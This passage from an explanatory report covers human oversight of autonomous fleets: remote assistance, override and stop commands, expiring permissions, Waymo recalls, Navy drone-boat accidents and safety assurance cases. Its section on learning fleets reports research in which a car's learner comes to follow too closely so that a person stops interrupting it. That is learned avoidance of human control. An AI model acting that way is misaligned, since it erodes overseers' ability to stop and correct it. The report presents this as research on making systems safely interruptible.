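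None of the seven companies disclosed how often their vehicles send requests for help. Waymo argues that the raw number means little because its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant responds. But without the request rate, outsiders can't calculate how many vehicles one person can supervise. The most useful figures for an emergency planner would be the longest wait for an assistant in the past year and the number of requests the team can handle per minute.

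The letters give more detail on what a vehicle does when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires that a missing answer not affect safety. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

| Company | Assistants on duty | What they can do | Protection if they are busy or out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 | Advise | A car that loses contact looks for a place to pull over |
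| Aurora | Not disclosed | Advise | The truck pulls off the road |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | Advise | The company reduces the number of robotaxis available, and a car can pull over by itself |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Advise | A car that loses contact makes a controlled stop |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Staff in a second city provide backup |

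Of the responses in the table, only the one in Zoox's letter reduces the number of requests. Tesla's remote driving may free a badly placed car sooner than a crew would, but it occupies one assistant throughout, so each person can supervise fewer vehicles.

The number of robotaxis one person can supervise is a poor guide to staffing delivery drones. A parked car can wait an hour for help, but a drone hovering on its reserve has only about six minutes. If 30 airborne drones shared one assistant and all needed 30 seconds of help at once, the last request would be resolved after 15 minutes. The operator would have to base the ratio of drones to assistants on the longest wait a drone's reserve allows, even if the average wait was close to zero.

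### When a vehicle should wait for approval

Waiting for a person is worthwhile if the answer prevents more harm than the delay causes:

$$pL > hW$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer prevents an accident, $L$ is the harm such an accident would do, $h$ is the harm from each minute of waiting and $W$ is the wait in minutes. Suppose a check prevents one collision in 10,000 crossings, and a collision is as bad as blocking a junction for 20,000 minutes. The check is then worth a wait of up to two minutes. On the invented fleet's normal day, the average wait is well below that limit. When the average wait reaches 25 minutes, the check does about 12 times as much harm as good.

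Human approval works best before a vehicle leaves its dock or depot. A drone waiting on the ground loses only working time, so if another is lost without explanation, a person should approve its replacement before launch, however long that takes. Waiting is more dangerous for a vehicle in a junction or in the air, particularly if the event that prompted the request is likely to affect the rest of the fleet.

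A vehicle that must request human confirmation on the road needs a time limit for the reply and a safe action to take if none arrives. At a traffic light that has lost power, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross, or turn off the road and park. Waymo's cars could already cross this way, but crossing without a reply removes the human check when the streets are most chaotic. Parking avoids that risk as long as there is enough space.

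A person could also answer once for all the cars in an area, as Waymo's new setting for power cuts allows. This replaces hundreds of requests with one decision, but a mistake would affect every car, so a second person should confirm the decision.

An operator can also use the fan-out formula to decide how many vehicles to keep on the road. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can support at most 241 vehicles that run for two hours between requests, but only 31 that run for 15 minutes. At 15 minutes, ten assistants could support at most 310 of the 800 vehicles. The operator would have to get the other 490 off the road before they stopped in traffic to wait for an answer.

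## Stopping, recalling or taking over a whole fleet

An override is a human command that stops, recalls or takes over vehicles regardless of their current plan. Getting hundreds of vehicles off the road requires an override, which works only if the command reaches every vehicle and each has a safe place to go and enough energy to get there.

### Four commands

| Command | Link it needs | Place it needs | Energy it needs |
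|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: hold position | One message, and another to resume | A position where waiting is safe | Enough to wait; a drone on a 20% reserve has about six minutes |
| Recall: return to base | One message, and more if the route closes | Room at the base for every vehicle | Enough for the journey |
| Take over: a person steers | A continuous two-way link with video and little delay | Wherever the person can steer it | Enough for the whole manoeuvre |
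| Shut down: cut the power to the motors | One message | A place where the vehicle can stay without power | None |

An operator who picks the wrong command can make things worse. Shutting down a hovering drone drops it on whatever is below. Some of the robotaxis stuck in San Francisco's fireworks jam could not have returned if recalled, because their batteries were flat. Taking over works for one badly placed vehicle but not for a fleet, since each vehicle needs its own driver.

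Each command also needs a digital signature to prove who sent it. The operator's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the vehicle checks the code with a matching public key. An attacker could still record a genuine "resume" command and send it again later, so every message needs a serial number that the vehicle accepts only once.

The more harm a false command could do, the more proof of authorization a fleet should require. A false pause delays a warehouse robot by a few minutes, so it makes sense to let anyone on the floor use a stop button without authentication. A false takeover gives a stranger control of the vehicle, so a takeover command should require stronger proof. Restarting should also be harder than stopping, because the person who pressed the button may be standing in front of the robot.

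### From the operator to the last drone

Suppose 40 drones are flying at 15 metres per second when the operator notices a helicopter approaching and orders a pause. The command goes out once a second, and the last drone receives it on the third attempt:

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Distance the drone covers (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the helicopter and presses the button | 10 | 150 |
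| The server signs and sends the command | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The third attempt reaches the last drone | 2 | 30 |
| The drone checks the signature and reacts | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The drone brakes to a hover | 5 | 37.5 |
| Total | 18 | 232.5 |

The operator accounts for more than half of the delay. A faster radio would help less than an alarm that warned of the helicopter a few seconds earlier.

The command has to go out several times because radio links lose messages. If each drone has a 5% chance of missing a message, the chance that all 40 hear a single broadcast is $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. Sending it twice raises this to 90%, and three times to 99.5%. These figures assume the losses are independent, but a drone behind a tall building may miss every attempt. The operator can then reach it only by another route, such as a second radio or a neighbouring drone that passes the message on.

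Repeated commands have to be harmless. If the same message switched between "pause" and "resume", a drone that received it twice would fly on.

The operator also needs to know which drones have stopped, but their replies can get lost too. With a 5% loss in each direction, about four of the 40 drones would fail to confirm a command sent once. About half of those would have stopped and lost only their reply, but the operator couldn't tell which. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. It is safest to treat every unconfirmed drone as if it had not stopped. A useful reply also reports that the drone is hovering, because a drone can receive a command and fail to carry it out.

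Part of a swarm can also miss a stop command if the drones relay messages to one another. Suppose one drone relays everything to 15 others and its radio fails. The operator's command stops the 25 drones still in contact, but the other 15 fly on, possibly into the ones now hovering in their path, and resending the command won't reach them.

Each drone therefore needs a rule for losing contact with the operator, such as pausing after five seconds without a message and then following its lost-link sequence. Only messages that originate with the operator must reset the timer. If any message from a neighbour could reset it, the 15 cut-off drones could keep one another flying until their batteries ran low.

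### Permission that expires

Under a stricter version of this rule, a vehicle may work only while it holds a recent, signed authorisation, and it goes to its safe state when that authorisation lapses. The operator can therefore stop every vehicle, including any that no message can reach, by ceasing to renew authorisations instead of sending a stop command.

If a permission lasts one minute and the operator renews it every ten seconds, a drone can miss five renewals in a row and keep working. A shorter permission stops a runaway drone sooner but also turns more ordinary outages into groundings. The last column below uses an invented network:

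| Permission lasts | Farthest a drone can fly on it at 15 m/s | Outages a year long enough to ground the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 150 metres | 100 |
| 1 minute | 900 metres | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 9 kilometres | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 27 kilometres | Fewer than 1 |

A 30-minute permission adds almost nothing for a drone that can fly for only 30 minutes anyway.

The main drawback is that a single outage grounds every drone within seconds, causing the same rush for landing and parking places as any mass return. An attacker can also end the mission with a radio jammer, without breaking the signature. A delivery company flying over a city can probably accept that risk, because grounded drones mostly mean late parcels, but a navy at war would be giving its enemy a way to stop its fleet.

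The permission timer should run in a runtime monitor with its own control over the motors, because a fault that makes the mission software ignore a stop command could also make it ignore the timer's expiry. The vehicle must also be able to tell a fresh permission from an old one. It can do this without relying on a clock that might be wrong, by sending the operator a random number and accepting only a signed reply that contains it.

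Somebody also has to decide what a renewal of permission means. If a server signs one automatically every ten seconds, the renewal shows only that the server is running, and the server would keep renewing permission for a misbehaving fleet. A person who had to press a button every ten seconds would soon press it without looking. Having a person approve each flight once, with the power to stop the automatic renewals during it, is more realistic.

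### When a fault no longer runs out of fuel

Manual refuelling used to limit how long a faulty drone could keep flying. A drone that did not respond to any command would still come down within 30 minutes, and it would not fly again until somebody changed its battery. That person might not find the fault but could leave the drone on the ground.

A drone that charges itself has no such limit. If it flies for 30 minutes and charges for 45, it makes about 19 flights a day. A fault that nobody noticed for a week could affect 134 flights and 67 hours in the air, instead of one half-hour flight. A ship designed for a year at sea, as *Defiant* was, could carry a fault for 17,520 times as long as a single 30-minute flight if it had enough fuel.

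When drones charge and repair themselves, people lose a regular chance to refuse to let them continue. Limited battery life was never a good safety device, though, because an empty battery can strand a vehicle anywhere. Staff who change dozens of batteries a shift will also put a fresh one in a faulty drone if it looks normal.

A natural reply is that people still control the chargers, the fuel and the spare parts, and can withhold them. How well this works depends mostly on how long the vehicle can continue without them:

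| What people withhold | Vehicle | How long it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Charging at the dock | Drone with a 30-minute battery | Up to 30 minutes |
| A new battery | Docked drone that flies ten times a day, with a battery rated for 400 cycles | Up to 40 days |
| Fuel and yard service | Ship built for a year at sea | Until its fuel runs out, or up to a year |
| Nothing they can easily withhold | Solar-powered boat | Until something breaks |

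The reply is convincing for a docked drone but weak for a ship. It also fails for a drone that charges from power lines, like the one tested in Odense, because an operator would have to cut power to the line's other customers to stop it.

A charging dock gives people little control over a fleet if the same dispatch software controls both the dock and the drones. A software fault that keeps sending drones out would also keep charging them. The charger needs a separate switch, or at least a separate account, that the dispatch software can't override.

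The charger may be the best place to enforce a permission that expires. A dock could always let a drone land but charge it only if a person had approved the next period of work. This would restore the old limit of one battery charge between human interventions without requiring anyone to visit the site, and an outage would leave the drones in their docks instead of sending them all home at once. The dock should still supply enough charge to move a drone away from a fire or flood. A similar arrangement is possible at sea if a crewed ship supplies the fuel, but the crew might wait weeks for a chance to refuse to refuel a vessel.

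### Police officers and road crews

People on the scene often have the best reason to stop a vehicle but have no account on the operator's system. A police officer directs traffic with a raised hand, and a road crew uses cones. Neither signal carries a digital signature, so the vehicle has to recognise it and decide whether to obey.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A recall in this legal sense is a notice of a safety defect, which for a robotaxi is usually fixed with a software update. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

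One recall concerns junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, which suggests that the software dropped the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. An order to stop should hold until somebody lifts it, although permission to go can lapse when the officer disappears.

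The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo met a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. In a rolling roadblock, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to pass, driving briefly onto the shoulder. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

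On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then also stopped its driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing there with specialists at the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

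Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the summer, gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The November filing lists eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a few days later three cars still drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. The filing dates this to 9 November. If it is the same event that the DMV dates to 5 November, it may have happened before the update, and so would be weaker evidence that the update failed.

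None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both points help show how dangerous the cars are overall, but not whether a road worker can rely on a cone to keep a Waymo out, which the worker needs to know before stepping into the lane.

Waymo's freeway ban worked very well as an override. The company removed freeways from the cars' operating domain, the set of conditions in which they may drive, so no car had to recognise a cone on a freeway. A road crew can't change the operating domain itself and would have to phone the company. San Francisco's dispatchers spent much of the December 2025 power cut on hold with Waymo.

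A software fix for the whole fleet also needs checking after it is installed. In November, NHTSA began asking why Waymo cars were still passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

In Hogan's harder cases, someone who isn't a police officer waves a car through a red light, or an officer directs it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. A workable rule would let almost anyone stop a car but require more evidence before a gesture could send it somewhere it wouldn't otherwise go. For example, the car could pull over and wait for a remote assistant to confirm the officer's instruction. Pranksters could then delay the car more easily, but that is less harmful than letting them direct it into traffic.

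### When the controlling ship is lost

At sea there may be nobody on the scene. In October 2026 the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel out with the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its strike group. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reports that the Navy would not name the model. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the problem of what happens to such vessels if the ship that controls them is lost.

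The same carrier also houses a centre for supporting the uncrewed MQ-25A aircraft (Barrett, 2026, *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*). If a navy controlled aircraft and vessels from one ship, losing that ship would be a common-cause failure for both. Returning to base is also slow at sea. The Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, has pointed to the difficulty of using uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At ten knots, that voyage takes about three weeks.

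A list of successors would let a destroyer take command when the carrier stops transmitting. However, the carrier may only have lost its antenna or switched off its radios to hide, and the vessel could then receive conflicting, validly signed orders from both ships.

Expiring permission can prevent this. Suppose the carrier's authority over the vessel lasts six hours after its last message. The destroyer takes command only when those six hours are certain to have passed, so the vessel never has two commanders. But if the carrier sent its last message just before it sank, nobody could redirect the vessel for up to six hours. At ten knots, it could travel 60 nautical miles in that time. It would need a default behavior for that period, such as circling in open water. Weapons policy would have to cover what an armed vessel may do in the meantime.

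Two accidents in 2025 show that the Navy had trouble stopping small boats even with people close by. In a test off California in July, one drone boat stalled. As officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat ran into its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before impact.

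Weeks earlier, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. This person is the only source for that explanation, as the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

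If that explanation is right, a stop command could have reached one program on a boat while another program still controlled the engine. A boat under tow should have a physical switch that disconnects its engine from all software, and the crew should check the switch before attaching the line. In the July test, drifting was unsafe for the stalled boat because another boat was moving fast nearby. Pausing every boat as soon as one stalled might have prevented the collision.

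### Fleets that learn from being stopped

A vehicle that uses reinforcement learning tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. If being stopped reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. In 2016 the researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a single learner as safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns.

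El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show why this isn't enough for a group. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash. Bob's car learns from these interruptions to follow too closely, since that earns it more reward. Adam's brakes still work, but he becomes afraid to use them, even on snow.

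Their definition for groups has two conditions. Every learner must go on trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt. And what a learner takes from a given experience must not depend on the interruptions:

$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the learners' estimates of the reward each action will bring, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta$ is the probability that a learner obeys an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that some common learning methods can meet the definition if each vehicle observes what all the others do. Vehicles that observe only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, unless they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

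The proofs assume a finite number of situations, complete knowledge of the current one and limits on the rewards. A real street meets few of these conditions. The first condition also has an awkward consequence, because a learner that always obeyed could never try some actions. It therefore has to ignore a shrinking share of interruptions. One of the permitted schedules is

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

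With $c$ set to 1, the learner would still ignore one interruption in ten after about 22,000 steps, and one in 20 after about 485 million. Ignoring a stop command may be acceptable in a simulator, but it isn't on a road. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every learner at every step, and they expect that faster schedules would be enough in practice.

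The theory also doesn't cover how a stop command reaches the fleet. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", which may be true of a single machine with a button on it. Getting the command to 40 drones over an unreliable radio link is a separate problem, even if the fleet never learns during operation. The theory matters more when a company trains new driving software on its fleet's records. Unless those records mark where a person intervened, the new software could learn the same lesson as Bob's car.

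## How an assurance case is built

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out the claims, the reasons for believing them and the assumptions behind them, so that other people can look for mistakes. The nuclear, rail and defence industries already use assurance cases, usually called "safety cases". To show that its fleet is safe, a company has to connect each protection to the hazards it deals with, even if it already has a sound reserve rule, a tested fallback controller and a stop command that reaches every vehicle.

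### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "charging a robot does not start a fire". Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true, such as test results, inspection records or a mathematical proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The context is the set of machines, places and conditions the claim covers. An assumption is something the authors accept without proof.

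Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN):

| Part of the case | Name in GSN | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Rectangle |
| Argument | Strategy | Parallelogram |
| Evidence | Solution | Circle |
| Context | Context | Rectangle with rounded ends |
| Assumption | Assumption | Oval marked "A" |

Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means the claim still needs support. The third version of the notation, in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), also lets writers attach a separate argument to any item to explain why a reader should trust it.

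This invented fragment for a warehouse robot has three levels: a main claim, two narrower claims and the evidence for each.

- Claim G1: Charging a robot does not start a fire.
  - Context: One model of robot and charger, indoors, at 5 to 35°C.
  - Strategy: Consider each way in which charging could start a fire.
  - Claim G2: The charger cuts the current before a dirty or worn contact overheats.
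    - Evidence: The charger cut the current in all 60 tests with worn contacts.
  - Claim G3: No robot with a damaged battery receives a charge.
    - Assumption: Robots report every collision.
    - Evidence: In all 40 tests, dispatch software sent a robot that had reported a collision to an isolated bay.

A reviewer should probably start with the strategy, because it works only if the list of causes is complete. This list is incomplete because neither G2 nor G3 covers what happened at Andover, where a fault in a charging unit ignited a robot's plastic lid. The gap is much easier to spot in a fragment this size than in a stack of test reports.

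### Doubts and how to record the answers

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the reasons for believing it. A log of a robot charging with a cracked battery would rebut G3. A broken bumper sensor would undercut it. A robot that cannot sense a collision does not report one, and all 40 tests used robots that did, so the tests would no longer be a good reason to believe G3, though it might still be true.

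*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter cases, calls for authors to search thoroughly for defeaters and defeat each one, either by showing through closer analysis that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the case so that the doubt no longer applies. If an investigation doesn't settle a doubt, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves the claim marked as unsupported, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

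In GSN, an engineer can draw a doubt as a "counter goal" pointing at the item it challenges. If the doubt succeeds, the engineer marks that item as defeated, according to *Dialectic Extension*, the manual page of a GSN drawing tool.

An answered doubt should stay in the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it and how much harm it could do. A record for the broken bumper sensor might contain:

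| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Doubt | A robot with a broken bumper sensor can crash and report nothing |
| Item in doubt | The assumption under G3 |
| Severity | High, because a damaged cell can catch fire during a normal charge |
| Answer | Robots now also detect crashes with a motion sensor, which caught all 30 test crashes with the bumper unplugged |
| Assumption behind the answer | The two sensors do not share a power supply |
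| Reasons to reopen it | A new motion sensor, or a crash that appears on video but not in the log |

If the authors deleted the doubt once they had answered it, an engineer who later fitted a cheaper motion sensor would not know that G3 depended on the old one.

### Methods for components and vehicles

Several published methods help engineers build a case or judge one. Most supply argument patterns, which are templates with blanks to fill in.

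| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The vehicle's safety requirements and a description of its surroundings | A safety case for one learned component |
| SACE | A concept for the vehicle and an agreed meaning of "sufficiently safe" | A safety case for one vehicle |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | An assessment of how well it meets the standard |
| AERoS | The swarm's hazards, equipment and surroundings | A safety case for the swarm's group behaviour |

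*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains AMLAS using the example of a car's stop-sign detector. AMLAS has six stages, which cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the first stage, engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

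Next, they translate these needs into a measurable requirement, in this case a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector has to reach it in rain, fog and glare, and with up to half of the sign hidden. The developers then collect suitable data and train the detector. Verification has to be independent of their work, and it uses new, deliberately difficult images, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Finally, engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the model's numbers less precisely, and monitor the detector in service.

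The translation is the step most likely to lose part of the original need. If engineers counted all the frames together, a detector that always missed one of 20 signs, perhaps because a branch hung over it, could still find signs in 95% of frames, but the car would drive through that sign's junction every time. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the chosen score against the original needs. However, they list the choice of precise measures as an open question, along with how to justify the data and how to keep the evidence valid through the product's life. AMLAS would suit a camera that checks propellers for damage, but it would not cover how the drone responds when it finds a damaged one.

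*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the assurance case for the whole vehicle. Engineers define where and how the vehicle will operate, identify hazardous scenarios and specify safe behaviour. They turn this into requirements and a design, look for failures the design could introduce, plan for operation outside the approved conditions and verify the result.

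SACE splits its main claim into two parts, that the vehicle is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe outside it. Both depend on describing the domain in enough detail. An office robot's engineers might list "walls" and forget that a laser sensor may not detect a glass one. The vehicle also has to detect when it leaves the domain, which is difficult when rain turns gradually into snow. A drone approved for winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of 20, might use a simpler limit of 12 to be safe.

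Handing control to a person can also be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. They also describe the "unsafe override", in which an operator misunderstands what a vehicle is doing and takes over while it is behaving safely. A fleet's assurance case therefore has to show both that the override command gets through and that people will use it well.

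SACE covers work done before deployment and leaves operation and maintenance to other processes. It also covers only one vehicle and leaves out the added problems of several working together. An assurance case for a self-maintaining fleet needs to address both omissions.

UL 4600, a standard for judging safety cases, goes further on both. Its scope statement, ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), includes infrastructure, support services and the whole lifecycle, and allows one case to cover a team of vehicles. An assessor could therefore ask about chargers, spare parts and repairs. But the standard does not cover how much a vehicle's human supervisors add to or reduce the risk, so it would not establish how many vehicles one person can watch. ULSE describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

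The third edition of UL 4600 added examples for driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Engineers still use the standard, now alongside newer ones, as in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026).

### AERoS and the cloakroom robots

A swarm needs its own assurance case because its behaviour arises from interactions between robots. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS to assure emergent behaviour instead of machine learning. Its example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

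In the first stage, engineers set the scope by listing the hazards, such as robots blocking an important route, and describing the building, the sensors and the radio. Each robot exchanges data only with others within five metres, so no robot has data on what the whole swarm is doing.

In the second stage, engineers turn the hazards into measurable requirements for the group:

| Subject | Example requirement |
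|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one a day without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
| Robots standing still | Fewer than 10% at a time, outside the delivery area |
| Longest stop | 100 seconds, outside the delivery area |
| Speed near guests | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres |
| Requests to trained staff | Fewer than five robots at a time |
| Supervision | One trained person for 5 to 20 robots |

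Further requirements cover partial failures. For instance, if half the robots lose the motors on half their wheels, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. This fault is worth testing because the e-puck trials showed that a robot with dead motors can badly hold back its neighbours.

Some of the numbers would be hard to use. When a tenth of the swarm has radio faults, any rise in hard collisions must stay below 0.1%. For a swarm that normally has one such collision every two days, that is one extra collision in about five and a half years, which nobody could confirm by counting. The limit on requests cannot stop a fifth robot from needing help, and that robot would have to wait without asking.

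The requirements also make no exception for charging. A robot that spent 45 minutes charging would break the 100-second rule, and a swarm with a tenth of its robots charging would break the rule on standing still. An engineer who added automatic charging would have to revise both rules and find another way to detect a robot that had broken down at its charger.

The third stage sets rules for the data. Engineers have to repeat simulations with every kind of fault and in every test environment, and define exactly what they are measuring. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery area and the robot has let go.

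In the fourth stage, engineers choose the rules that each robot follows, either by hand or by letting software evolve them, and test whether the group does its job. In the fifth, they check the result against the safety requirements. Simulations or real robots are suitable for testing the effect of broken wheels, while a mathematical model can estimate how long robots are likely to stand still.

In the last stage, engineers put the rules into the real robots. They record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and run trials in a closed storage area with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

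Abeywickrama and colleagues have carried out only part of this. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulated copy of a laboratory four metres square. The unchecked requirement is that every person near the robots carry a device that reports their location, which would be hard to arrange for 10,000 guests. Group behaviour can change with the size of the group, so results from a small room are weak evidence about a large event. The team leaves a complete worked example to future work.

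### What regulators want in a case

Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report what British regulators and safety bodies expect. Representatives of six organisations, covering workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation, met in Manchester in September 2024. After six talks, the participants split into groups to discuss inspection robots in four invented but realistic scenarios:

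| Scenario | Some of what the group wanted a case to cover |
|---|---|
| Robot checking for landslips beside a railway | Straying into operational areas, trespassers and theft |
| Robot photographing a radioactive room | Failures with nobody there to help, battery disposal and long-term wear |
| Robots inspecting pier supports underwater | Sensor accuracy, changing sea conditions and steady performance over repeated tasks |
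| Drone that finds and puts out fires | Unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations, and cyberattacks |

Across the groups, participants wanted several kinds of testing, and proof that a person could intervene effectively. The report also lists evidence of maintenance and of recovery from malfunctions, and calls for authors to state their assumptions.

Only the nuclear group raised battery disposal, possibly because a battery from a radioactive room may itself be contaminated. That group also raised wear, as did the underwater group, less directly, in its concern about repeated tasks. The drone group is not recorded as raising either issue, although drones wear out batteries quickly. These are opinions from one day of discussion, and nobody reviewed a finished assurance case. The speakers are anonymous and the report doesn't include how many supported each point, so it is more useful as a checklist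 than as a measure of what regulators would require.

### When the approved vehicle no longer exists

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper about AI software agents, points out that traditional assurance cases assume that the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. All three assumptions are weaker for a fleet that maintains itself. If each of 50 docked drones needs a new battery every 40 days, the fleet gets more than one a day, or about 456 a year, and no assessor could reassess the fleet after each replacement.

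Software updates are less frequent but change every vehicle at once. One update made the height sensors on Amazon's drones more susceptible to rain, so any earlier test in the rain was evidence only about the previous version.

The authors of a case can prepare for this by attaching live measurements to its claims. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold, and crossing it means that the claim no longer holds. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while others give early warning, such as a contact that runs hotter each week. For the warehouse robot, an operator might choose these limits:

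| Measurement | Start a review | Withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in contact temperature above the room's | 30°C | 50°C |
| Collisions on video that a robot did not report | 1 in a month | 3 in a month |
| Chargers that someone has inspected in the past 90 days | Below 95% | Below 80% |

The limits need evidence too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a change in operating conditions may invalidate the calibration behind a threshold even if the system remains safe. If the operator had set a fixed limit of 60°C, a contact running 40°C hotter than its surroundings would exceed it in a warehouse at 25°C but not in one at 5°C. The table therefore uses the rise above room temperature.

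A rule for withdrawing approval has to specify how much of the system to stop. One overheated charging contact might justify closing one charger, whereas three unreported collisions cast doubt on every robot with the same sensor. Withdrawal should block new departures but let vehicles already at work reach a safe state. A missing measurement should be treated as a bad one, because otherwise a charger with a broken thermometer would stay in service. The decision to withdraw approval should be made by someone who doesn't lose money when vehicles stop.

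Approval of an assurance case should expire, like the signed permissions whose expiry stops a drone that its operator cannot reach. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a safety case for an AI model, recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a case stays valid, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

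### Cases that change during operation

Updating a case by hand is slow, costly and prone to error. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating some of the work. Engineers would label each claim with the measurements that could undermine it and the cost of replacing its evidence. When a monitor detected a broken assumption, software would mark the affected claim as reopened. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and produce new evidence for those that were invalid or uncertain.

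So far the team has built only the part that works before deployment. When engineers change a requirement or get a new result from one of the two verification tools, software rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

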